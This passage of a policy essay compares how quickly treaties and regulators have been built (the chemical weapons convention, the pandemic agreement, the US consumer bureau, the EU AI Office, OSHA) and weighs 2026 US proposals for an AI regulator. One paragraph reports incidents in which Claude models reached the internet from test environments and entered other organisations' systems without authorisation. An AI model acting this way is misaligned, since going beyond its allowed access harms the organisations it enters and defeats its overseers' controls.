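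The drafters required every named state to ratify because a test ban without the countries able to test would achieve little. They put full coverage ahead of an early start, but so far some of those states have not ratified and the treaty is not in force. SIPRI's history gives an older example. In 1922 France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States concluded a treaty that restricted submarines and banned poison gas. It never took effect because France refused to ratify it, for reasons unrelated to gas. The evidence that such a rule is risky is therefore only two cases, 74 years apart, but the point needs little more evidence because the rule lets any one named state block the treaty.

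Requiring many ratifications can also cause delay, even when they can come from any country. The chemical treaty needed 65, which took from January 1993 to October 1996 to collect, and its terms then required a 180-day wait. The cluster munitions treaty needed 30 and was in force 20 months after signature, while 26 states had ratified the IAEA's statute within nine months. Other factors matter too, since the biological weapons treaty needed only 22 ratifications and took almost three years. Four treaties are too few to show how much delay each extra ratification adds.

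The test ban organisation has also started work before its treaty enters into force. Its preparatory commission in Vienna has built a worldwide network of stations that detect signs of nuclear explosions, and the network detected North Korea's tests. But nobody can demand an inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. Governments can therefore set up the technical part of a verification system provisionally if they are willing to pay for it. Setting up monitoring stations is easier than sending inspectors into a country that does not want them, because most stations are in countries that agreed to host them.

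### The pandemic agreement: a deadline without a vote

In December 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, WHO members agreed to negotiate a treaty on preparing for the next pandemic. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) describes how the talks ended. In the last scheduled week, negotiators met for 24 hours without a break and still disagreed about whether drug companies should ever have to share their technology. They settled the dispute a few days later with a footnote defining the words "as mutually agreed". On 19 May 2025, Slovakia forced a vote in committee, which approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted it the next day.

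Negotiators got that far by moving the most difficult subject into an annex to be completed later. The annex is to set out how countries will share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and what they will get in return when companies turn these into vaccines and medicines. The IAEA's founders also postponed their most difficult subject, but they opened the agency before settling it. The WHO's members agreed that nobody could sign the pandemic agreement until the Assembly had adopted the annex.

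The annex was due in May 2026. Negotiators missed that date, and the Assembly gave them until its 2027 session, or an earlier special session, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional organisation for the Americas. By November 2026 they had opened their ninth formal meeting. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target. Five years after governments decided to negotiate, the agreement has no signatures or ratifications. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, and countries then ratify at the same pace as they did the chemical weapons treaty, the agreement will reach the 60 ratifications it needs in about 2031.

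Companies want quick access to pathogens. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African and several other developing countries fear they will hand over samples and then be the last to get vaccines. The African countries have proposed that pathogen material and data stay under national or regional control, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. Pakistan argued that countries will share quickly when they "can see what comes back".

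Some delegations told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that the stakes were too high to rush. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the main negotiations, warns against delay. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), she says that the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start of a long negotiation move on. This turnover slows the talks further, because their successors have to learn the subject and may reopen old compromises. In November the WHO brought Amprou back to help lead the annex talks.

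The Assembly can vote, as the Slovak case showed, but negotiators have sought consensus on the annex, presumably because a majority cannot force outvoted countries to send samples or donate vaccines. The deadline therefore had little force, and when it passed, every WHO member supported an extension.

### The Oslo Process: speed without the great powers

The campaign to ban cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, handled the same problems differently. Governments had been discussing these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state could block a decision. In 2007 a group of them gave up on this and began separate talks in Oslo. Wan and colleagues pick out four features of these talks:

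- States committed themselves to the goal of a ban before negotiations began.
- They set a deadline of two years.
- The rules allowed decisions by vote, so no state had a veto.
- Campaign groups took part alongside governments.

They had a text in 15 months. It came into force three and a half years after the first meeting, and more than 100 countries have joined.

The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons openly in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has still made using them damaging to a state's reputation. That is plausible, but they don't measure the damage, and it was not enough to deter either army. The treaty also has no inspectorate, so it shows how quickly like-minded states can agree on a rule but offers little evidence of how quickly they could build a body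 to enforce one.

The four features arrived together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The pandemic annex suggests that a deadline alone does little. Agreeing on the goal beforehand probably helped a lot, because it kept out the states that would have argued for a weaker text. The landmine ban used the same method. Canada launched that process in October 1996, and states signed the treaty 14 months later, again without the United States, Russia and China.

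Wan and colleagues want governments to do the same with autonomous weapons instead of waiting for the states that are building them. They admit that the resulting treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers. A country that gives up its cluster munitions and landmines protects civilians wherever it might have fought, whatever the great powers do. But a treaty on the most advanced AI systems would protect far fewer people if the countries that build those systems did not join.

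Going ahead without a great power can also bring it in. The Soviet Union joined the IAEA talks 14 months after the United States said it would proceed alone. It had a strong reason to join, since the agency would otherwise have been a Western club. The pandemic talks are a weaker case. The United States stopped attending in early 2025 after announcing that it would leave the WHO, and according to Greenup and Morich, some observers thought its absence made the other delegations more constructive. But the same observers also mentioned funding cuts and a general sense of urgency, and the United States has not come back.

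### Do fewer parties mean a faster start?

The number of states able to block a decision is a better guide to speed in these cases than the number of parties, which the trade data pointed to as a main cause of slow negotiations. More than 100 states agreed on a ban on cluster munitions within 15 months, while a treaty among five failed in 1922. Two-thirds majorities protected the IAEA's draft statute, and its board later outvoted India and the Soviet Union on safeguards. The Oslo negotiators could also vote. Negotiators on chemical weapons and the pandemic annex worked by consensus, and any of 44 states can block the test ban by not ratifying it. More cases support this explanation than any other here, but all of them are cases that people remember, and a random sample might look different.

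Small groups still helped by drafting texts for larger ones to approve. Eight countries and then twelve drafted the IAEA's statute. Talks between the Soviet Union and the United States revived the chemical weapons negotiations. Countries in a large group can also form blocs, which reduces the number of separate positions. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, said on the *Global Health Matters* podcast that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the pandemic talks while African countries might have one or two. According to Health Policy Watch, which reported the conversation, working as a group helped 47 countries take a common position. Blocs make a negotiation easier to follow, but they may make it harder for any one member to compromise.

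### Crises help most when a text or a body already exists

The historical cases only partly support the assumption, common among people who expect little from AI diplomacy today, that a disaster would change everything. Hiroshima showed the danger of a technology as clearly as any event has, but the first attempt at international control still failed. Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and the negotiation it prompted is still unfinished five years later.

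Crises sped up the negotiations on chemical weapons. Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s added urgency to the talks, and the threat of chemical attack in the 1991 Gulf War helped negotiators reach final agreement in September 1992. By then they had been working from a common draft for eight years. Similarly, Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when things were going well and gave it a larger role when they went badly, as they did after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and after the agency's safeguards failed in Iraq and North Korea. Each time, they could strengthen an organisation that already had staff and a legal mandate.

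Some crises make agreement less likely. Britain proposed a far-reaching treaty on chemical and biological weapons in 1933, but the conference discussing it stopped work in January 1936 as relations in Europe and Asia deteriorated. Italy had just begun using gas in Abyssinia, and other countries failed to agree on a response. Rival governments may cooperate after an accident that frightens them equally, but an attack by one of them is more likely to divide them.

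This partly supports Drexel's suggestion that states should found an AI body with very light duties now and add more after a serious accident. The IAEA grew in much this way. But the biological weapons treaty, which also started with light duties, still has no inspectors after half a century.

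## Does AI need a new national regulator, and how long would one take to build?

A government can create a national regulator without any other country's consent, so it avoids the vetoes and ratifications that delay treaties. Whether it should create one depends on what it wants to regulate. Banks use AI to decide who gets a loan and hospitals use it to read scans, and both already have regulators. But a handful of companies train general-purpose models, which customers put to thousands of uses, and no US agency has a legal duty to supervise that work. Opponents of a new regulator are usually thinking about the banks and hospitals, while supporters are usually thinking about the companies that train the models.

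### What existing agencies can and cannot reach

In 2023 Montgomery argued for using existing agencies mainly because they could act quickly. They can act under laws they already enforce, but they may still act late. In April of that year four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, jointly declared that the laws they enforced applied to automated systems. In December, without a new statute, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, because the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. But Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the order came three years after the practice ended.

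Sector knowledge is a better argument. By 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Its reviewers know how to judge a clinical trial, and a general AI agency would have to hire doctors and statisticians or defer to the FDA. But by law the FDA reviews a device for the use its maker intends, so a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and claims no medical use for it can stay outside that review, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

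The AI incidents of 2026 fell into a similar gap. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents too. No bank or hospital regulator had reason to watch those tests. Prosecutors can charge people with hacking, but the main US hacking statute depends on a person's intent, and apparently nobody at these companies intended a break-in.

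Opponents of a new agency can reply that Congress could give the missing powers to an existing body. This is a fair reply, and it narrows the dispute to which body should get the powers and how independent it should be.

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that rejected a new AI regulator and left AI to existing ones, such as those for data protection, competition and finance. In April it announced a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute. Ministers thought sector regulators could handle the uses of AI, but they wanted a new body to study the models.

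### Scattered authority, expertise and capture

The best historical evidence for a dedicated body comes from US consumer finance. Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting borrowers and savers, but it was no agency's main job. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, power to ban unfair mortgage lending. The Fed did not issue broad rules under that power until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and banks could switch regulators by changing their charters. Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to that office in 2007. The agencies had legal powers, staff and deep knowledge of the sector, but they did not stop the bad loans.

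When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the new agency could take over a large body of lending laws from seven existing agencies. No federal agency has comparable laws on training AI models, so a new AI regulator would have to develop more of its rules from scratch. Putting all the authority in one agency also gives opponents a single target, as the later cutbacks at the bureau suggest.

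Scarce expertise is a second reason to concentrate AI oversight in one agency. Few people can test whether a frontier model can design a pathogen or break into a network, and AI companies pay them very well. It would make little sense for the FDA, the FTC and a dozen other agencies to compete for them separately. Funding matters as much as structure. Britain gave its taskforce £100 million at the start, while Congress allowed the equivalent American institute up to $10 million in its first full year. But scarce expertise justifies only a central team of testers, which could share its findings with every existing regulator without issuing any rules itself.

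Economists call it *capture* when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to keep competitors out. An agency that supervises one small industry is more exposed to capture than one that supervises hundreds, because its staff deal with the same few companies every week and may hope to work for them later. Capture is a serious worry with frontier AI, where a few companies employ many of the people who understand the technology.

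Older agencies, such as the Office of Thrift Supervision, are also vulnerable to capture. The Federal Aviation Administration had decades of experience, yet it let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months. The risk seems to depend more on who funds an agency, where its staff work after they leave and whether it can check a company's work itself than on the agency's age.

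Thierer and others also warned that a single AI agency would have to cover everything from hospitals to lorries. This was a reasonable objection to the "Department of AI" people were discussing in 2023, but the current bills in Congress are much narrower. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of one of them, says it focuses only on the handful of companies at the leading edge (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A regulator with that remit would leave the FDA in charge of medical devices.

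So there is a strong case for a dedicated regulator to oversee the companies that train frontier models, but a weak case for one to oversee most uses of AI. The remaining question is whether such a regulator would arrive too late.

### The consumer bureau opened in a year

A new agency's founding, hiring, first rule and first enforcement action can be years apart, but people who say that new agencies are slow often don't distinguish between them.

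President Barack Obama's administration proposed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in June 2009. Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the bureau, on 21 July 2010, and the bureau opened exactly a year later. On its first day it could supervise the largest banks and take complaints about credit cards. It had more than 600 employees by the end of September 2011 and nearly 1,000 a year later.

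Four provisions in the statute made this possible:

- The bureau took over functions from seven agencies, along with some of their staff and the regulations they had already written.
- The Treasury secretary had to pick a transfer date 6 to 12 months away, and could extend the wait to 18 months at most.
- The Treasury could build the bureau before it had a director.
- The bureau's money came from the Federal Reserve, so it did not have to ask Congress for a budget each year.

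The new parts of the job took longer than the inherited ones. The bureau could not fully use its powers over payday lenders and other nonbank companies until it had a director. Republican senators refused to confirm one, so Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012 while the Senate was away, and the bureau began supervising those companies the next day. It issued its first major rule that month, on fees for sending money abroad, but the rule did not take effect until October 2013. Its first enforcement action came in July 2012, when Capital One agreed to refund about $140 million to some two million customers whom its call centres had misled.

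The bureau therefore took 12 months from statute to opening, 18 to its first major rule, 24 to its first enforcement action and 39 until the rule took effect. People can use this record to argue that agencies are fast or slow, depending on which milestone they quote.

The 12-month figure is also the least useful one for AI, because a regulator of frontier models would inherit hardly any rules, though it could take over a team of testers and some working relationships with the companies. Its first year might look more like the bureau's slow start with payday lenders.

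Other US cases show how much political support matters. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September, and gave it a year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport. It hired tens of thousands of people and met the deadline. In 2007 Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, an independent agency. The board has only five seats, yet the Senate confirmed nobody to the new version until 2012, and it had no chair until 2013. These cases are hand-picked extremes, so they are no basis for estimating the average. They do show that the size of the task is a poor guide to how long it will take, since a large agency with strong backing from the president and the Senate can open years sooner than a small one without it.

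### Britain skipped the statute and Europe wrote a long one

The UK institute shows how quickly a government can move without legislation. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned the taskforce announced in April 2023 into the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. He needed no bill because ministers can set up a team inside a department and pay for it from the department's budget. In May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce was announced, the institute published test results for five models it did not name. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

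Testing is the institute's main job, so 13 months is a fair measure of how long it took to start working. But it began without a statute, so it could test only what companies agreed to share. It had no right to demand a model or stop a release, and a regulator could not work without those powers.

The EU did things the long way round. The European Commission, its executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models and no AI Office. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating, and they added a chapter on such models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. Its duties then start in stages:

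| Duties under the AI Act | Start date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission's power to fine those makers | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
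| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |

The AI Office took much less time to create than the law it enforces. The Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024, before the Act was in force, and reorganised an existing department to house it that June, with plans for about 140 staff. The Commission could do this because the Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The Office then organised the drafting of a code of practice, a voluntary guide to how companies can meet their duties. The code came out in July 2025, about ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began, and Meta refused to sign it.

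The EU postponed the broad duties, which cover hiring, credit, schools and medical products. These needed technical standards that were not ready and supervisors in 27 countries, some of which had not named any. Rules for a small number of model makers, overseen by one office, started on the planned date. This supports the objection to wide remits, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the model makers could rely on a voluntary code and the Office could not fine anyone in its first year of overseeing them. If the EU had insisted on finished standards for models too, those duties might also have been delayed.

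Side by side, the three bodies look like this:

| Stage | US consumer bureau | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Statute, July 2010 | Announcement, November 2023 | Commission decision, January 2024 |
| Staffing | Over 600 people by September 2011 | Took over the taskforce's team | About 140 posts planned in May 2024 |
| First rule | January 2012 | No power to make rules | Voluntary code, July 2025 |
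| First enforcement | July 2012 | No power to enforce | Power to fine from August 2026 |

In the EU, most of the delay came before the AI Act was in force, and enacting it took more than three years. Congress took 13 months to pass the law creating the consumer bureau, after the worst financial crisis in decades, and it has still not created the federal AI agency that Altman and Marcus asked for in May 2023. New agencies are slow largely because legislatures are slow, and a narrow rule that needs its own statute has to get through the same legislature.

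### The regulators in the 2026 bills

The United States already has a small team that could become a regulator. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It currently exists at the discretion of the executive branch. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

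Obernolte also wanted a bigger role for the centre. His discussion draft for a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act paired it with "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would check developers' work, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. On 23 July he introduced a slimmer bill, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

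*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, describes the bill's three tiers of developers as introduced. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue that has also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework, register and pay for an independent annual audit. A top tier covers "very large" developers. The commentary calls the Act a "visibility bill at heart" because most of these duties only let the government see what companies are doing, but the bill also includes an emergency power. The bill would override state laws on three specific functions.

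The tiers partly address the fear that regulation protects big companies from small ones. A start-up below the computing threshold would have no obligations, and one just above it would not need an auditor. The largest companies could still lobby over where the thresholds are set.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills as of early December. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not yet put his name to the revision. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have drafted the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger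 state laws.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Every advanced model needs approval first | Commerce secretary can block a model |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Developers must qualify for approval | Government sets them and models must meet them |
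| Republican sponsor | None so far | None | One |

The designs differ most in how much the government would have to do itself. The SAFE AI Act would need the most hiring, because its evaluators would work inside several companies at once and test models before the companies use them internally, which takes scarce and expensive skills. Private verifiers could probably start sooner, since some already work for the companies. If a law requires approval before release, as the MONITOR Act does, a short-staffed regulator would either delay good models or approve models it had not properly examined.

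Private verifiers also need someone to check them, as financial auditors do. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned large fees from the company and approved accounts that hid its debts. Congress responded in July 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board was ready to operate by April 2003 but did not discipline its first firm until May 2005. A system of private AI audits might also start quickly, yet it could still take years to learn which auditors are reliable.

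The SAFE AI Act would regulate more than the others. It would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep humans meaningfully in charge of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties.

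Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after passage, or in January 2029 if Congress passed it in July 2027. Hashim calls this "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI. It is long, but the consumer bureau took about as much time to issue its first major rule, and it had seven agencies to draw on. A much shorter period might only mean that the duties began before anyone could check compliance, or that Congress postponed them, as the EU did.

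To cover the gap, the sponsors would let the Commerce secretary order an emergency halt almost as soon as the bill became law. This copies a sensible feature of the consumer bureau, which used some of its powers while it was still building the rest. But the secretary would first have to know about the emergency, and for the first 18 months would depend mostly on voluntary testing, the companies' own reports and whatever state laws require.

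Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department saves time because the testers are already there, but it also makes the regulator easier for the president to influence. In November 2026, officials at the centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The article describes the centre as an independent division of the department, and the arrangement has raised concern about that independence. A statute could protect the director from dismissal and give the body its own income. But in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the consumer bureau's director, so an AI agency might not stay independent for long.

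None of the three bills is law. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January have to start again. Companies are also lobbying over the content. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act, and thinks it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. If a weak regulator is the easiest kind to pass, founding one quickly is not much of an advantage.

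### Could the industry regulate itself in the meantime?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a body funded by the AI industry and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. This model is attractive for AI because an industry body can pay close to industry salaries and change its rules without waiting for Congress.

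But FINRA depends on the government. A 1938 statute provides its legal basis, brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI version with real powers would need a statute to compel membership and a public regulator to supervise it, though Hassabis's plan could make that regulator smaller and cheaper.

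Government supervision has also mattered in practice. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to act when dealers on the Nasdaq exchange kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide at investors' expense. That organisation had thousands of members, and a body with six large members, each paying a big share of the budget, would find it even harder to punish one of them.

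Nuclear power offers a more encouraging example. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. They had good reason to take it seriously, because another accident anywhere could have ended the industry. They also answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut down a plant. AI companies may share the first motive, since a disaster at one would hurt them all, but they have no equivalent of the commission.

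The United States instead has voluntary arrangements, which were introduced quickly. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August. It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not tell what the tests involved.

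On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Mascellino describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an external auditor should assess it, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. It creates no legal duties now, but Trump called it morally binding.

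Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). By mid-October a White House task force on AI, known as the Super Intelligence Force, had adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It started with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

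If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors three months after the accord. No regulator discussed here took its first enforcement action nearly that quickly, but hiring an auditor is more like staffing a regulator than enforcing rules. An auditor starts doing its job when it reports on a company's controls, and the useful test of the arrangement will be how the company and others respond to a bad report.

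The companies will also choose who judges them, as Enron did. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that their income would not depend on pleasing the company. The clearinghouse would be a more modest institution than a licensing agency, and it would repair the weakest part of the accord.

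On 16 September, before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders seeking more than the accord would provide. They asked Congress to let the government set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accepted that voluntary transparency was progress but wrote that it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Under the accord, a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different auditor, and no federal official has the power to object.

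## Are targeted rules really faster?

The case for targeted measures assumes that an agency with staff and legal powers can write a narrow rule quickly. In the United States, writing one can take longer than negotiating a treaty. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, timed 58 major standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work to the final text. The quickest standard took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolding at building sites, took 19 years.

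Most of the OSHA standards in GAO's average dealt with one kind of hazard, such as cotton dust or unsafe ladders, and OSHA already had inspectors to enforce them. By comparison, international agreements since 1945 took an average of 2.9 years, not counting ratification. GAO's average also leaves out standards that were still unfinished, such as the one for silica dust, which OSHA worked on from 1997 to 2016.

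### Why OSHA took so long

OSHA took 39 months on average to turn a proposed standard into a final one, so more than half of the total time, about 54 months, passed before the public saw a draft. OSHA has to show that every affected industry can comply and can afford to, which means visiting workplaces where the employer may refuse to let OSHA's staff in. If it wants to survey an industry, designing the survey and getting White House approval takes at least a year. Moran (2012), in *Workplace Safety and Health*, Senate testimony about the same study, said that the process takes about eight months longer because OSHA must consult small businesses, which only three federal agencies have to do.

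OSHA also delayed several standards in the 1990s when it shifted its priorities to ergonomics, which here meant preventing injuries from lifting and repetitive work. It published the ergonomics standard in November 2000, after more than eight years of work, and Congress cancelled it four months later.

The third cause was the courts, which by law demand more evidence from OSHA than from most regulators. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene because OSHA had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk, and the agency needed seven more years to issue a limit that lasted. The fastest standard in GAO's data, from 1989, set or updated limits for more than 400 air contaminants, but an appeals court struck it down in 1992. Some experts told GAO that such defeats had made OSHA overcautious, though OSHA officials denied trying to make their standards "bulletproof".

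OSHA is therefore slow even by American standards, and an AI rule from another agency could be much quicker. Deadlines may also help. Congress or the courts set them for nine of the 58 standards, and these took 55 months on average, against about 100 for the other 49. For at least three of the nine, Congress also waived some of the usual procedure. But Congress may have set deadlines where the hazards were already well understood, and 55 months is still longer than a four-year presidential term.

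### Emergency standards after Covid-19

According to the Congressional Research Service, OSHA can also issue an emergency standard that takes effect on publication if workers face "grave danger" and need the standard to protect them. A permanent standard must replace it within six months, but OSHA takes more than seven years on average to issue one. A court blocked an emergency standard on asbestos soon after OSHA issued it in 1983, and the agency did not issue another until the pandemic.

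In September 2021 President Joe Biden announced that large employers would have to get their workers vaccinated or tested every week. Eight weeks later, on 5 November, OSHA published an emergency standard for employers with at least 100 workers. The Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January 2022 by six votes to three. According to ASSP's *Supreme Court Rules on OSHA Emergency Temporary Standard for Vaccination and Testing* (2022), the Court held that Congress had authorised workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures. OSHA withdrew the standard 82 days after publishing it.

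OSHA issued a narrower emergency standard, for health care workers, in June 2021. It survived in court, but OSHA withdrew most of it that December without a permanent replacement. Unions sued to make the agency issue a permanent one, but the judges ruled that they had no power to dictate the agency's timetable, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. OSHA gave up on the permanent standard in January 2025.

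The vaccination case shows the risk of trying to regulate AI quickly under an old statute. Not waiting for Congress let OSHA write that standard in a few weeks, but the agency lost in court because Congress had not clearly given it the power to do so.

### Four quick measures on AI

Some governments have acted on AI much faster than OSHA did on ladders:

| Measure | Trigger | Legal effect | Time between |
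|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on AI voices in robocalls | Fake calls to voters, 21 January 2024 | 8 February 2024 | 18 days |
| China's rules on generative AI | Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 15 August 2023 | 8½ months |
| US licences for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely | Decision not to enforce an earlier chip rule, May 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 18 months |
| US reviews of new frontier models | Reports of models' hacking abilities, 2026 | None, since the reviews are voluntary | – |

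The robocall ruling is the fastest. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters got automated calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A 1991 law already banned most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled that a voice made by AI counts as artificial, and the ruling took effect the day it came out.

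The FCC had been studying the question since the previous November, so the work took longer than 18 days. The agency also did not need the ruling to punish those responsible. It used older rules against faking the caller's number to fine the political consultant behind the calls $6 million and to reach a $1 million settlement with a telephone company that carried them. The ruling probably mattered more as a warning to other callers.

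China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, took comments for a month, and brought the final version into force in August. Providers whose services could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms, and keep content in line with "core socialist values". About two weeks after the rules took effect, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public with official approval. The regulator had softened the draft considerably. For example, companies no longer had to guarantee that their training data were accurate, and the rules no longer covered systems that companies did not offer to the public.

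The US chip rule took three days or 18 months, depending on how you measure it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed it on 16 November 2026 and it took effect on 19 November, with public comments to follow until January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. Data centres already providing that computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

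But the problem was much older than the filing. In May 2025 the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system Biden's government had issued that January. According to Quartz (2026), this created an opening for Chinese AI companies that may have obtained Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS told exporters in May 2026 that sales to those subsidiaries had needed a licence since 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports. Dealing with companies that rented the chips instead of buying them took almost six more months. Even then, the rule may not have come from an existing agency's expertise, since BIS (2026) announced that it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

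### The voluntary reviews

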